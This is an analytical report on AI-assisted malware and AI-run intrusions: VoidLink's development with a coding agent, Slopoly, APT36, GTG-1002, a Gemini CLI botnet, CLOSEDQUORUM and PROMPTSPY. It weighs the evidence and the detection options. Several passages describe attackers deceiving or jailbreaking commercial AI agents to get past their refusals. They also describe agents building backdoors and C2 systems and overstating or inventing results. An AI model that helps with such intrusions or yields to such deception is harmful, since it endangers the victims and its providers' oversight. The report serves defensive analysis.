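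AI was used to develop VoidLink, but none of the published analyses reports a model running inside the implant. Some coverage has assumed there is one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*, the head of a security company proposes decoys that would expose "the malware's agentic core". Decoys may well still help against VoidLink's operators.

Accounts of VoidLink tend to combine three separate claims: that someone built it quickly, that it is well designed, and that it stays hidden in practice. The public evidence that it was built quickly is good, though less precise than headlines make it seem. The evidence on design is mixed, and there is almost none on how long VoidLink stayed hidden.

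### From a plan to 88,000 lines

Researchers know how VoidLink was developed because its developer was careless. The developer used TRAE SOLO, the paid AI agent in a programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The tool automatically saves helper files that preserve parts of the user's instructions. The developer apparently copied these files to a server along with VoidLink's source code and left the folder open to anyone who found it.

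The earliest planning file, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams: a core team working in the programming language Zig, an "arsenal" team in C and a backend team in Go. The files later described the project as 30 weeks of work. But a test report dated 4 December, a week after the first plan, describes a working version with more than 88,000 lines of code. By then someone had submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, which is how Check Point Research came to study it.

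Check Point's researchers came to believe that a language model had written the plans, which at first looked like the work of a well-funded organisation. In the samples they were tracking, the malware gained features far faster than the planned schedule allowed. The documents also had the uniform, exhaustive style of a language model, and the helper files still contained a request for this kind of plan. The source code followed the written coding standards so closely that the researchers had little doubt the developer's AI agent had worked from them. If a model invented the three teams to organise the work, the files are not evidence that three teams of people existed.

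The evidence that AI wrote VoidLink is stronger than the evidence that it had a single developer. The files show how the work was organised, but nothing published from them shows how many people gave the instructions, and two or three colleagues could have shared the job. In January, Check Point's researchers wrote that one individual was "likely" in charge. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) drops the qualifier without offering new evidence on this point.

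The line count may also be unreliable. It works out at over 12,000 lines a day, too many for one person to review carefully. It comes from the developer's own test report, in a project whose documents a model seems to have written, and it may include code that existed before the week began. The copy on VirusTotal is better evidence because it shows, independently of the report, that a compiled program existed.

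### Rebuilding VoidLink from its own documents

Check Point Research then tried to repeat the process. Its researchers gave the recovered documents to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and had it carry out the plan in sprints, short blocks of work that each end with tested code. The model began to produce code that resembled the original in structure and content. The researchers attribute this to the documents, which were detailed enough to leave a model little room for interpretation, but they note that the choice of model still affects the code's quality and style.

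The reconstruction makes it believable that a model wrote most of VoidLink. It is weak evidence about speed or quality, because the researchers published no measure of how closely the rebuilt code resembled the original, no timings and no results from running it. They also skipped the design stage, since the documents already contained the finished design. A more informative experiment would give a programmer of similar skill only what the developer had on 27 November, then record how long the programmer took to build a working implant and how much of the code they had to repair.

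### What the developer brought

The developer already had some material to work from on 27 November. The instructions refer to an existing codebase and a file on C2 architecture, which probably contained the basis of the design. Check Point Research thinks the codebase was minimal and was later completely rewritten. The developer handled testing, integration and revisions to the specifications, and got a commercial AI tool to do the rest despite its safeguards.

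VoidLink's development may have started from more than a minimal codebase. Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, found VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025, more than two months before the first planning file. Talos thinks these victims had version 1.0 and that Check Point's files record the development of version 2.0. If that is right, the week of development produced a new version of a tool that intruders were already using. The model could still have written nearly all of the new version, but a developer who had seen an earlier version work would know much better what to ask for.

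It also isn't clear how much time AI saved. Check Point Research writes in its March digest that a 30-week effort by three teams took under a week, but the 30 weeks came from the AI-generated plan. Nobody measured how long a human team would need, and a model's estimate for an imaginary team is not a sound baseline. Talos makes a more modest and probably safer claim. It refers to a development time of about two months and says that a small team would struggle to match even that without an AI-enabled programming tool.

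Analysts disagree about how skilled the developer was. Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, published its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) on 16 January, four days before Check Point published the development files. From five samples, Sysdig's researchers estimated a 70–80% probability that AI had assisted the work. They pointed to identically formatted debugging messages and placeholder data such as the name "John Doe". They thought a skilled Chinese-speaking developer had supplied the architecture and security expertise and used AI for the routine parts.

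Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, an analysis of leaked source code for the framework's rootkits, reaches the more worrying conclusion that people with moderate knowledge of Linux can now produce a rootkit like this by working with a model. Both analyses cite comments written in Chinese, but Sysdig treated precise technical comments as a sign of human expertise, while Elastic treated comments that explain obvious steps as a sign that a model wrote them. A model that receives instructions in Chinese will often write comments in Chinese, so the language alone doesn't favour Sysdig's reading. Elastic's conclusion about moderate knowledge is also hard to establish from source code, which doesn't show what its author could have done without a model.

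Sysdig had suspected AI involvement from the samples alone, although Check Point Research later argued that it had been invisible until the developer's security lapse and that analysts should therefore assume it by default. The leaked files were still needed to show how much of the work a model had done, and other developers may not make the same mistake.

### Features for a long stay

VoidLink's listed features cover nearly everything an intruder needs to keep access. Check Point Research lists 35 plugins, three of them for persistence. One launches the implant at startup, another launches it on a schedule, and the third launches it when certain other programs start. An operator who used all three would have some protection if a defender found and removed only one.

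The framework also has three kinds of rootkit and chooses one based on the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. They can hide the implant's files, processes and network connections, as well as themselves. Rootkits that load into the Linux kernel normally have to match its exact version, which limits where they work. Krasue, an earlier piece of malware, carried seven ready-made rootkits and could hide only on the kernel versions they matched. VoidLink's implant can have its C2 server build one for the machine it is on. Sysdig believes VoidLink is the first documented malware to do this.

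Building rootkits on demand could matter more later in a long intrusion than on the first day. Administrators update server kernels, and a rootkit built for the old kernel may not load on the new one. VoidLink's server could supply a replacement if the implant survived the update and could still contact it. This is an inference from the design, and none of the analyses reports a test of it.

For C2, VoidLink can disguise its messages as ordinary web traffic or send them through DNS lookups or ping messages. Having several channels helps when a defender blocks one. The ping channel reaches the rootkit directly, so an operator might still be able to give it orders after losing the main connection.

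The feature closest to an operator's judgement is what Check Point Research calls adaptive stealth. The implant looks for security products, calculates a risk score for the machine and suggests a strategy that other parts of the framework follow. On a closely monitored machine, it scans the network more slowly. It also records how busy the machine usually is and can time its contact with the C2 server to match, including by limiting it to working hours. Volt Typhoon's operators seem to exercise similar restraint manually, but they know far more about their targets than a program can infer from processor load.

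VoidLink's default timing seems poorly suited to staying unnoticed for months. In the values that Sysdig extracted, the implant waits no more than a few seconds between contacts even when it has found a security product, or more than 10,000 contacts a day. One of the delays is shorter when a security product is present than when there is none, so either the code contains a mistake or the analysis mislabels a value. Operators can change the interval while the implant is running, so long-term stealth would depend on a careful operator lengthening it.

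VoidLink can also wipe logs and command histories, and it deletes itself if it detects tampering. Self-deletion protects the operator's methods and perhaps other footholds, but the operator loses access to the machine. Missing logs may alert a defender who keeps copies elsewhere.

### Faults in the samples

Analysts have found a fair number of faults and loose ends in the framework. *VoidLink*, Downing's analysis for the security firm Ontinue, adds several that suggest nobody read the code closely.

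| What analysts found | Source | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The network that lets implants relay messages for one another is incomplete | Check Point Research | A machine without internet access may be out of reach |
| A plugin for gaining higher privileges would not work | Check Point Research | The operator needs another method |
| A test plugin does nothing | Check Point Research | None, apart from clutter |
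| Two of the rootkit's control channels number the same commands differently | Sysdig | Mistakes by anyone who mixes them up |
| The numbered startup phases skip 7 and use 5 twice | Downing | Probably harmless |
| Detailed debugging messages remain in the program | Downing | Easier analysis once someone has a copy |

Most of these faults would not end an intrusion. They are the kind of inconsistency that arises when a model writes parts of a program in separate sessions and nobody reconciles them. Downing explains the startup phases this way, and Sysdig similarly thought the two control channels had evolved independently.

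Downing describes the file he examined as a production program and infers from its leftover messages that its author did little manual cleanup. The same file is among the samples Check Point Research had published a month earlier, and many of those samples contained debugging information that suggested they were unfinished builds. Leftover messages are normal in an unfinished build, so they are weaker evidence of carelessness than Downing suggests. They also don't show what a finished version would look like.

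The same uncertainty explains some of the disagreement over what to call VoidLink. Downing says it is "not a proof of concept", because it works and has a real C2 server behind it. Cisco Talos calls it a "near-production-ready proof of concept", and Check Point's March digest calls it deployment-ready. All three descriptions fit a framework that ran on real machines while parts of it were unfinished. None is based on a published test of what remains of VoidLink after several restarts.

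### Ten attempts to hide a connection

The leaked rootkit source gives the best view of how the code developed. Elastic Security Labs attributes the leaked source code, compiled modules and deployment scripts to the same Chinese-speaking developer or group. It found at least four generations of the rootkit, covering Linux systems from the old CentOS 7 to Ubuntu 22.04. Elastic doesn't date the generations, so we can't tell how many were written in the week after 27 November.

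One folder contains ten successive attempts to hide network connections from a single Linux tool, and six attempts to hide running programs. Some of the abandoned code still has comments that list one approach after another, which Elastic's researchers think are traces of a model's reasoning. The developer replaced an earlier method of hiding connections, which had made the kernel unstable. Such a fault is serious for a long-term intruder because a kernel error can crash the whole server, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. An administrator will then investigate the crash.

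Elastic concludes that a person set the requirements and tested the code on real systems, while the model wrote the first versions and fixed them in response to errors. The modules compiled for particular kernels and the long series of ten attempts support this. So the model could produce a working rootkit, but it needed someone to run the code and notice when it failed. The number of attempts doesn't show how hard this was for the person. A coding agent can produce a new version in minutes, and a human programmer working alone might also have needed several tries.

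This testing was mostly to see whether the code worked. Elastic describes no records of how long the rootkit ran without a crash or whether it escaped a working EDR product. The leak includes a script that reloads the rootkit at startup and hides any implant running only in memory, so the developer had planned for restarts. But the script loads a single file from a fixed location, so it would presumably fail after a kernel update unless someone replaced the file. It also writes its own log, which Elastic lists among the traces defenders can look for.

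Elastic also argues that the developer used the rootkit on actual targets, because the control script's usage examples contain two real IP addresses at the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud. This inference is weak. Sysdig and Downing both found one of these addresses in the implant, as the address of its C2 server, and Elastic itself lists both as the operator's. The examples could easily come from a developer testing the rootkit on rented servers.

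Elastic Security Labs and Sysdig both expect defenders to be able to find VoidLink. Elastic recommends comparing different views of the same machine, because a rootkit that removes a connection from one list may leave it in another. It advises making some of these checks from a trusted system, since the rootkit alters what the infected machine reports. Sysdig notes that a default rule in Falco, an open-source monitoring tool, already detects VoidLink's loader running programs from memory. The rule matches a general behaviour rather than particular code.

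Neither firm reports how often these methods succeed in a trial, and both have products to sell. The methods also help only where someone has installed monitoring and reads the alerts. A VoidLink operator could choose unmonitored machines, as BRICKSTORM's operators did.

### Victims without dwell times

As of 13 January 2026, Check Point Research had seen no evidence of VoidLink infections. On 10 February, Cisco Talos reported that a group it calls UAT-9921 had used VoidLink against multiple victims between September 2025 and January 2026. Most were technology companies, and some were in financial services. Talos believes with medium confidence that the group has been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily using VoidLink throughout.

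UAT-9921 gets in with stolen passwords or through a known type of flaw in server software. It then installs the VoidLink implant to hide its presence and runs VoidLink's C2 server on compromised machines. From there it scans for more targets inside and outside the victim's network. Cisco Talos found no sign that the group uses AI tools during the intrusions themselves, so people seem to have decided when to move and when to wait.

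The report does not state how many victims there were, how the intrusions were discovered or how long any of them lasted. The campaign ran for five months, from September to January, but the implant could have stayed on a single victim's systems for all of that time or only a few hours. No VoidLink infection that Talos had dated by January could have lasted much more than five months. Some may have matched the espionage median of 122 days, but nothing published shows that any did.

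VoidLink had victims from September, but no public analysis appeared until Check Point's in January. That gap is weak evidence of stealth, because victims may notice a rare tool without it being publicised, and security firms often handle an intrusion long before they write about it. There is also some evidence against stealth, since Talos saw the group scan whole blocks of internet addresses, which is easily noticed and can put its access to the scanning machine at risk.

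If Talos has the versions right, the early victims had a different version from the one documented in Check Point's files. Talos doesn't establish how much of version 1.0 a model wrote, or whether version 2.0 had reached any victims by January. The strongest evidence of AI authorship and the strongest evidence of real use may therefore concern different versions of VoidLink.

Talos cannot rule out that the activity was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation pays people to attack it as a test. VoidLink records every action and gives its users three levels of access, including a view-only level. Talos finds such features unusual in attack frameworks and well suited to work under legal or corporate supervision. They might be weaker evidence of such supervision here than in hand-written malware, because ordinary business software has the same features and a coding model could add them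 by default. If the victims had agreed to the intrusions, there would be no known case of a hostile intruder using VoidLink.

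## AI-written backdoors and AI-run operations in real intrusions

VoidLink's development files show how a model wrote it, but nobody has published how long it stayed on a victim's machine. Four other cases from 2025 and 2026 are intrusions with known victims. AI helped write the implants in two, and an AI agent did much of the operator's work in the other two.

| Case | What AI did | Time on record | How it came to light |
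|---|---|---|---|
| Slopoly | Probably wrote a backdoor | More than a week on one server | IBM investigated a ransomware attack |
| APT36 | Helped write many implants and tools | At least nine weeks of control messages, across all victims | Bitdefender hasn't said what first led it to the victims |
| GTG-1002 | Carried out most steps of an espionage campaign | None published | Anthropic noticed misuse of its own model |
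| Gemini CLI botnet | Built and ran the C2 system | About a month of the operator's logs | TrendAI obtained the logs |

None of these figures is a full dwell time, because none runs from a known first entry to a known discovery.

### Slopoly, a backdoor in a ransomware attack

X-Force, IBM's security research team, found Slopoly in early 2026 while investigating a ransomware attack by a gang it tracks as Hive0163. According to IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, the gang got in by tricking someone into running a malicious script and then installed several backdoors. Late in the attack, it added Slopoly, a script that checks in with a C2 server, runs the commands it receives and sends back the results.

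IBM thinks a language model probably wrote the script, mainly because of its style. It has extensive comments, thorough logging and error handling, and an unused function that may be left over from an earlier round of prompting. The comments describe the program as polymorphic, but it can't change its own code. These signs are not conclusive, since careful programmers also write comments and leave unused code behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group had stronger evidence in May 2026, when it concluded with high confidence that a model had helped criminals develop an exploit. The exploit's comments included an invented severity score, which a human author would have little reason to make up.

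Slopoly relied on a scheduled task to relaunch it, and IBM reports that the gang used the backdoor to keep access to the server for more than a week. IBM gives no start or end date and doesn't say whether the server restarted in that time. IBM also couldn't recover any of the commands the gang ran through Slopoly, so the evidence doesn't show that anyone depended on it.

The gang probably didn't depend on Slopoly. Two of its established backdoors were already in place, and it used one of them to install the script. IBM suspects that Hive0163 was testing the new tool in a live attack, which seems the most natural explanation. If so, removing Slopoly would have hindered the gang very little, and the week it stayed in place is better evidence about the victim's defences than about the script.

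Slopoly was noisy. It sent a status message every 30 seconds and checked for new commands every 50, or about 4,600 contacts a day. IBM doesn't say what security software the server had or whether anyone noticed the traffic before the ransomware investigation.

IBM calls Slopoly technically "mediocre at best" but fully functional. IBM couldn't identify the model that wrote it but thinks the quality points to a less advanced one. Another member of the X-Force team told IT Brew (2026) that the mediocrity is "likely temporary". IBM's main worry is that criminals could quickly and cheaply have a new backdoor written for each attack, which would make attacks harder to connect. Slopoly is weak evidence for this because IBM didn't measure how long it took to write.

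### APT36 and the case for many mediocre implants

*APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues at the security firm Bitdefender, describes a much larger collection of AI-assisted malware. They link the campaign with medium confidence to APT36, a Pakistani espionage group also known as Transparent Tribe. The campaign mainly targeted the Indian government and Indian embassies abroad. The attribution rests mostly on a familiar mix of tools, including a loader that had appeared in older campaigns. The loader is better evidence than the other tools, which many groups use.

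Schipor and colleagues consider the evidence of AI assistance conclusive. Metadata in the malware projects points to code editors with built-in AI, and the programs' status messages often contain emojis. The group behind the malware also produced new variants every day. The metadata is the strongest of these clues, but it can't show how much of the code a model wrote. The researchers call such malware "vibeware", after "vibe coding", in which a programmer tells a model what to build and accepts most of what it writes.

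APT36 kept its access mainly through redundancy. Most of the identified victims had several implants at once, each written in a different programming language and using its own C2 channel, so the group could lose one and return through another. It also kept Cobalt Strike and Havoc, two established tools for controlling compromised machines, in case the newer implants failed. Those established tools might have been enough on their own, so it is hard to credit AI with the group's continued access.

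Extra implants improve persistence but make the intrusion easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a defender has a 30% chance of finding each implant in a given month, independently of the others. With three implants, the chance of finding all of them is under 3% (0.3³), but the chance of finding at least one is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Three implants are therefore better for the intruder than one if defenders delete only the file they found, but worse if they wipe the whole machine. Schipor and colleagues don't report what the victims did after finding an implant.

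The group wrote many of its tools in Nim, Zig and Crystal, languages that few programmers use. Security vendors have seen less malware in these languages, so their products' rules may fit it less well. Learning a new language used to take a malware developer considerable time, but a model can now translate a working program in minutes. Schipor and colleagues make two points about this that, as with rewritten code, could both be right. They argue that it "resets" detection, but they also call the group's new approach a technical regression, because modern products monitor what a program does.

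Bitdefender had an unusually good chance to test this, because one of the backdoors, ZigShell, appears to be a direct translation of another, CrystalShell. Their commands are nearly identical, and they differ mainly in programming language and some file-transfer features. Comparing how often security products caught each one would have given some idea of how much the language matters. Schipor and colleagues publish no detection rates, so their claims about both the advantage and its limits are based on judgement, and they work for a company that sells behavioural detection.

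AI may have helped more with C2. APT36's implants exchanged messages with their operators through Slack, Discord and Google Sheets, which many offices use every day. These services have extensive public documentation and sample code, which models have learned from. Schipor and colleagues argue, plausibly, that models are therefore good at writing this part of an implant. But the service's owner can close the account, and the channels also left a record. The researchers describe commands that the operators sent through Slack and Discord.

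Many of the tools had defects:

- A program for stealing browser passwords still had placeholder text where the C2 address should have been, so it could never send anything back.
- CrystalShell's developers seem to have planned a shared list of every compromised machine, but they never wrote the code that would fill it.
- When an operator asked CrystalShell whether a machine was online, the program first reset the time of last contact, so the answer was always yes.
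- One loader only opened the Windows calculator, which suggests an unfinished experiment.

The first defect made a tool useless for theft, but none of the four would necessarily have ended the group's access. The status error is probably harmless, because an implant that has stopped running can't respond. So the faults are better evidence of careless development than of brief access. People also operated the implants by hand and often made mistakes in their commands.

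The earliest messages through CrystalShell and ZigShell date from 8 December 2025, and they were still continuing when Schipor and colleagues wrote their report. The newest samples they describe are dated 9 February 2026, so the campaign lasted at least nine weeks. The researchers give no figures for individual victims, who may have had an implant for anything from a day to the whole campaign. Nine weeks is about half of Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, though the two figures measure different things.

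### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

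The group built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude. Claude worked mostly with open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks. It searched for flaws, exploited them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. The framework recorded what each instance had done, so an operation could resume days later without a person reconstructing the earlier work.

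People chose the targets and decided when to escalate. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the choice of data to take. They also had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, but it doesn't define a unit of work. Its two worked examples allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Even if the person took the longest time and Claude the shortest, the person's share is about 14% in each case. The estimate is believable as a share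 of time, at least for the examples Anthropic chose. It is a weaker guide to whose work mattered most, because the person's few minutes included the decision to attack.

Claude also set up lasting access at least once. In the database example, it created a backdoor user account before the person's review at the end. Like the stolen accounts that Volt Typhoon uses, such an account keeps working after a restart and requires no implant. But an administrator who checks the list of users could notice a new account.

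Anthropic says evidence suggests that GTG-1002 handed persistent access to other teams for "sustained operations" once the first intrusions had achieved their goals. It doesn't describe the evidence or say how long those teams stayed or whether they used AI. The public account therefore describes an AI agent breaking in and collecting data, but leaves open whether an agent could have maintained covert access in the months afterward.

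Claude's mistakes suggest that those months would have been difficult. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors could also be dangerous for an intruder who wants to stay hidden. Every attempt to log in with a false password leaves a record, and an agent that wrongly treats its backup access as working may give up the access it has.

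Anthropic doesn't report how long any of the intrusions lasted. Its investigation took ten days, during which it closed the group's Claude accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations where it considered it appropriate. This cut off the group's access to Claude but didn't remove any backdoor accounts on victims' systems. Anthropic doesn't say whether the victims removed those backdoor accounts, or whether any victim had noticed the intrusion before hearing about it.

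#### How much of the account can outsiders check?

Other security researchers soon questioned the report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes critics who called it "made up" or thought Anthropic had overstated what happened. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) focused on the autonomy estimate. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to search their networks. As CyberScoop reported, he also objected that the techniques were already widely available.

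The complaint about indicators is fair, because without them defenders can't look for GTG-1002 and outsiders can't connect the campaign to intrusions they have already investigated. But indicators wouldn't show how much of the work Claude did. That claim depends on Anthropic's own records, so confirming it would take an independent reviewer with access to the logs. Beaumont's objection that the techniques were familiar is weaker, because Anthropic also says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools and argues that the novelty was having a model operate them.

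Anthropic makes a similar argument from more cases in its later work. In a study of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the ability to orchestrate an operation, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. All of this evidence comes from one company's view of its own users, so it covers what people asked Claude to do in much more detail than what victims saw.

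### A botnet run through Gemini CLI

The most detailed public record of an AI agent maintaining a command-and-control (C2) system comes from a case involving a dental clinic. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (July 2026) describes how a criminal known as "bandcampro" used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, to run a botnet, a group of compromised computers under one person's control. The original research is TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from a research team at the security firm Trend Micro.

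TrendAI obtained 200 logs of the criminal's sessions with the agent, dated 19 March to 21 April 2026. The logs are better evidence of AI involvement than a script's style or a company's summary, though TrendAI doesn't say how it got them. Bandcampro controlled eight computers at the clinic and had access to its patient database. He typed requests in Russian, for instance asking which machines were online. The agent then wrote the software, set up the servers, sent commands to the clinic's computers and fixed faults.

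#### What happened in six minutes

The six minutes in both titles refer to a change of server. Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the botnet's old connections, so bandcampro had the agent write a guide to the system and then carry out the move. TrendAI's timeline shows that the new server was running six minutes later, but the clinic's computers weren't yet under control.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
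|---|---|
| 12:42 | Bandcampro tells the agent to begin |
| 12:48 | The new server is running |
| 14:20 | He returns from a break, and the agent reports that no machines have connected |
| 15:12 | The agent finds that traffic is being divided between the old and new servers |
| 15:22 | He shuts down the old server, and the agent confirms that every machine has reconnected |

Getting the botnet working again therefore took two hours and 40 minutes, including the break. TrendAI's figure of ten minutes for the later debugging covers only the time after the agent had identified the problem. The agent still did well to notice that the machines were missing, find a cause that could have puzzled a human administrator and tell bandcampro what to do.

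TrendAI concludes that taking down a criminal's servers will have less effect when an agent can rebuild them so quickly. That may be true of the servers, but this case doesn't test recovery from a takedown, because Bandcampro still controlled the old server. The two servers must also have been reachable at the same address for traffic to divide between them. After a takedown he might have lost that address too, and the implants could not have used a new server without knowing where to find it.

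#### Where the agent fell short

The implant on the clinic's computers was simple. It could relaunch after a restart, but it contacted its server every five seconds, or more than 17,000 times a day, and had no features for evading detection. TrendAI thinks an experienced developer could have written it in a day. The agent contributed to lasting access by keeping the C2 system running when defenders interfered with part of it, which is an operator's job. None of this required much stealth, and TrendAI doesn't say how closely anyone was monitoring the clinic.

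TrendAI's figures for how bandcampro and the agent divided the work are less reliable than the logs behind them. TrendAI reports that bandcampro wrote 11% of the text and the agent 89%, which would mean the agent wrote about eight times as much, but it also reports that the agent wrote twelve times as many words. Text is also a poor measure of work, because coding agents write at length about everything they do. TrendAI credits the agent with 80% of the system's design and 90% of the fault-finding, but doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers.

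Some tasks failed. The agent refused to build a network worm, though on other occasions it helped bandcampro get past its own refusals. In another case, it had a collection of stolen passwords and identified a company's internal administration page, but the attempt failed because the session had grown too long and the model lost track of the task.

That failure matters for long-term access because an operator has to keep track for months of which machines it controls and what it has already tried. Agents can partly solve this by keeping notes. Bandcampro's whole system fitted into three text files that a fresh session could read, and GTG-1002's framework kept similar records of its progress. Google Threat Intelligence Group has described a suspected Chinese group that gave its agent a separate memory system for tracking targets. Notes help an agent resume a task, but they can also preserve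 its errors. An agent could make up a password, record it as working, and rely on it weeks later.

The logs cover 34 days, counting both the first and the last, but they don't show how long bandcampro had access to the clinic's network. The botnet was running before the server change on 23 March, so his access began earlier, but TrendAI gives no date for the first infection. It also doesn't say when he lost access or whether the clinic ever found him.

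### An attack with nobody in charge

In both agent cases, investigators learned about the intrusion from the attacker's use of AI. Anthropic saw what its users were doing, and TrendAI had the criminal's session logs. Neither case shows whether the victims' own defences would have caught the intruder, or how soon.

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a more automated operation on 16 November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe AI ran the whole intrusion without human involvement. GTG-1002 still needed human approval to attack. The newer system watches for security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, then writes and launches an exploit. Data on one of its servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

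The operation also had scripts for installing web shells, including one that deleted rival intruders' web shells. Removing rivals could help an intruder keep access to a website for longer, since a careless competitor may attract attention. But according to Otto, Google found that the tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Otto gives no figure for how long any access lasted. The system suits an intruder who wants to break into many websites quickly and can tolerate losing most of them.

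It also used both commercial models and models running on the intruders' own equipment. Anthropic could discover GTG-1002 because the group sent its work through Claude. No provider sees requests to a locally hosted model, so the victim's own monitoring would have to catch that part of the operation.

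## Implants that call AI services while they run

At the dental clinic, the AI agent ran on the criminal's side, and the implants were simple programs that took orders from a server. An implant can also contact an AI service directly from the victim's machine, as PromptLock and HONESTCUE did to get new code. CLOSEDQUORUM uses models to choose the implant's next step. PROMPTSPY uses a model to read a phone's screen and help the malware stay open. SesameOp uses an AI company's service to hold messages between the implant and its operator, and no model reads them.

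SesameOp is the only one of the three with a known victim. The intruders who used it had been in the network for months, but they got no help from a model's reasoning.

### Four models vote on the next step

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, describes it as the first publicly documented Windows implant to hand its tactical decisions to a panel of commercial AI models. Fetterman works at Cisco Talos, which published the analysis on 22 September 2026.

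The implant queries up to four models in turn: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each model picks an action from a fixed menu, and the implant carries out the one with the most votes. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, the options are to steal data, inject code into another program, or set up persistence. In a tie, the implant follows DeepSeek. If DeepSeek refuses, is unavailable or replies in the wrong format, the implant turns to Qwen, then Mistral, then Gemini.

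Fetterman confirmed this decision loop by static analysis (examining a program's code without running it). The public sample couldn't have worked as it was, because it had placeholders instead of keys to the AI services (secret strings that identify the customer's account) and a dummy address for the Discord channel that receives the results. Talos therefore never saw the implant send a question, count the votes and act on the answer. It also has no confirmation that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim.

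CLOSEDQUORUM still looks more like an unfinished criminal product than a research prototype. Traces in the program led Fetterman to its developer's posts, dating back to 2025, on criminal forums about payment card fraud. He also found development builds into which the developer had compiled real keys. SC Media reports that Talos thinks the developer planned to offer the implant as a service, with each customer's keys built into their copy.

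Static analysis is good evidence of how a program should behave, but it can't show how often the models would refuse to answer or whether their choices would be any good. The most useful missing test would compare the program with a version that follows a fixed order, such as setting up persistence first and then stealing data. If the models nearly always choose the same order, a few lines of ordinary code would do just as well. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) made a similar criticism in February, describing the practical impact of AI-driven malware so far as limited, largely experimental, and often easy to reproduce with traditional decision rules.

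Voting may not improve the choices much, because it helps most when the models make different mistakes, and these four all get the same description of the machine. If that description leaves out a security product, all four could make the same bad choice.

Fetterman thinks the main advance is what he calls effort displacement. A whole phase of the attack moves from the operator to the software, which can carry on while the operator sleeps. This would be a real change in an intrusion where someone would otherwise type commands, but less of one in password theft, since criminals have long used programs that collect and send off passwords without supervision. In that kind of malware, the models mostly replace a fixed list of steps.

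The reported options also don't include waiting, which Volt Typhoon's operators do for long periods. An implant that always has to choose between stealing, injecting and persisting can't wait, however well its models reason. A developer could easily add waiting as an option, but the models would then need enough information about the organisation to choose it at the right time.

Malware with a model built into its operation also still seems rare. Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, a tool that searches file records for traces such as embedded prompts and the addresses of AI services. Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026) reports that Fetterman had expected to find dozens of documented families but found only nine, several of which were researchers' proofs of concept. Months of searching with CAIRN turned up another 20 samples that nobody had reported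 publicly. The true number could be higher, because a careful developer might hide the traces CAIRN looks for. But several samples can belong to one family, so the 20 samples may not represent 20 new families.

Cisco Talos described another example, VOLTA, on 31 October. Its *Threat Spotlight* summarises VOLTA as a program that steals passwords and wallets, then uses AI models to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. This fits Check Point Research's prediction that AI would be most useful to intruders for analysing data and choosing targets. VOLTA deletes itself, so the case has little to do with staying hidden for months.

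### A model that reads a phone's screen

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET reported in February 2026, uses a model for a much narrower task, one directly related to persistence. According to Computer Weekly's *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI*, the backdoor's main purpose is to run a remote-control module on the victim's phone, which lets the operators take screenshots, record activity and capture lock-screen data.

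Android users can close an app by swiping it off the list of recently used apps, and Android can also close apps by itself. PROMPTSPY tries to prevent both by pinning itself to the list. The steps for pinning an app differ between phones, which is a problem for malware that taps fixed points on the screen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android Malware Hijacks Google Gemini to Stay Hidden* explains that such instructions depend on layouts that vary between devices.

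PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a text description of everything visible on the screen. Gemini replies with a gesture and a position, such as a tap on a particular button, and the malware performs the gesture. Using a model makes sense here because a developer would otherwise need to write separate instructions for many kinds of phone.

Ordinary code does most of the other work. Knowles (2026), in *Android PromptSpy malware harnesses Gemini for stealth*, notes that the AI component is separate from the remote control. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes several other features that help the operators keep their access:

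- An invisible layer covers the uninstall button, so nothing happens when the user taps it.
- The operators can relaunch the backdoor on an inactive phone by sending a message through Firebase, a Google service for app developers.
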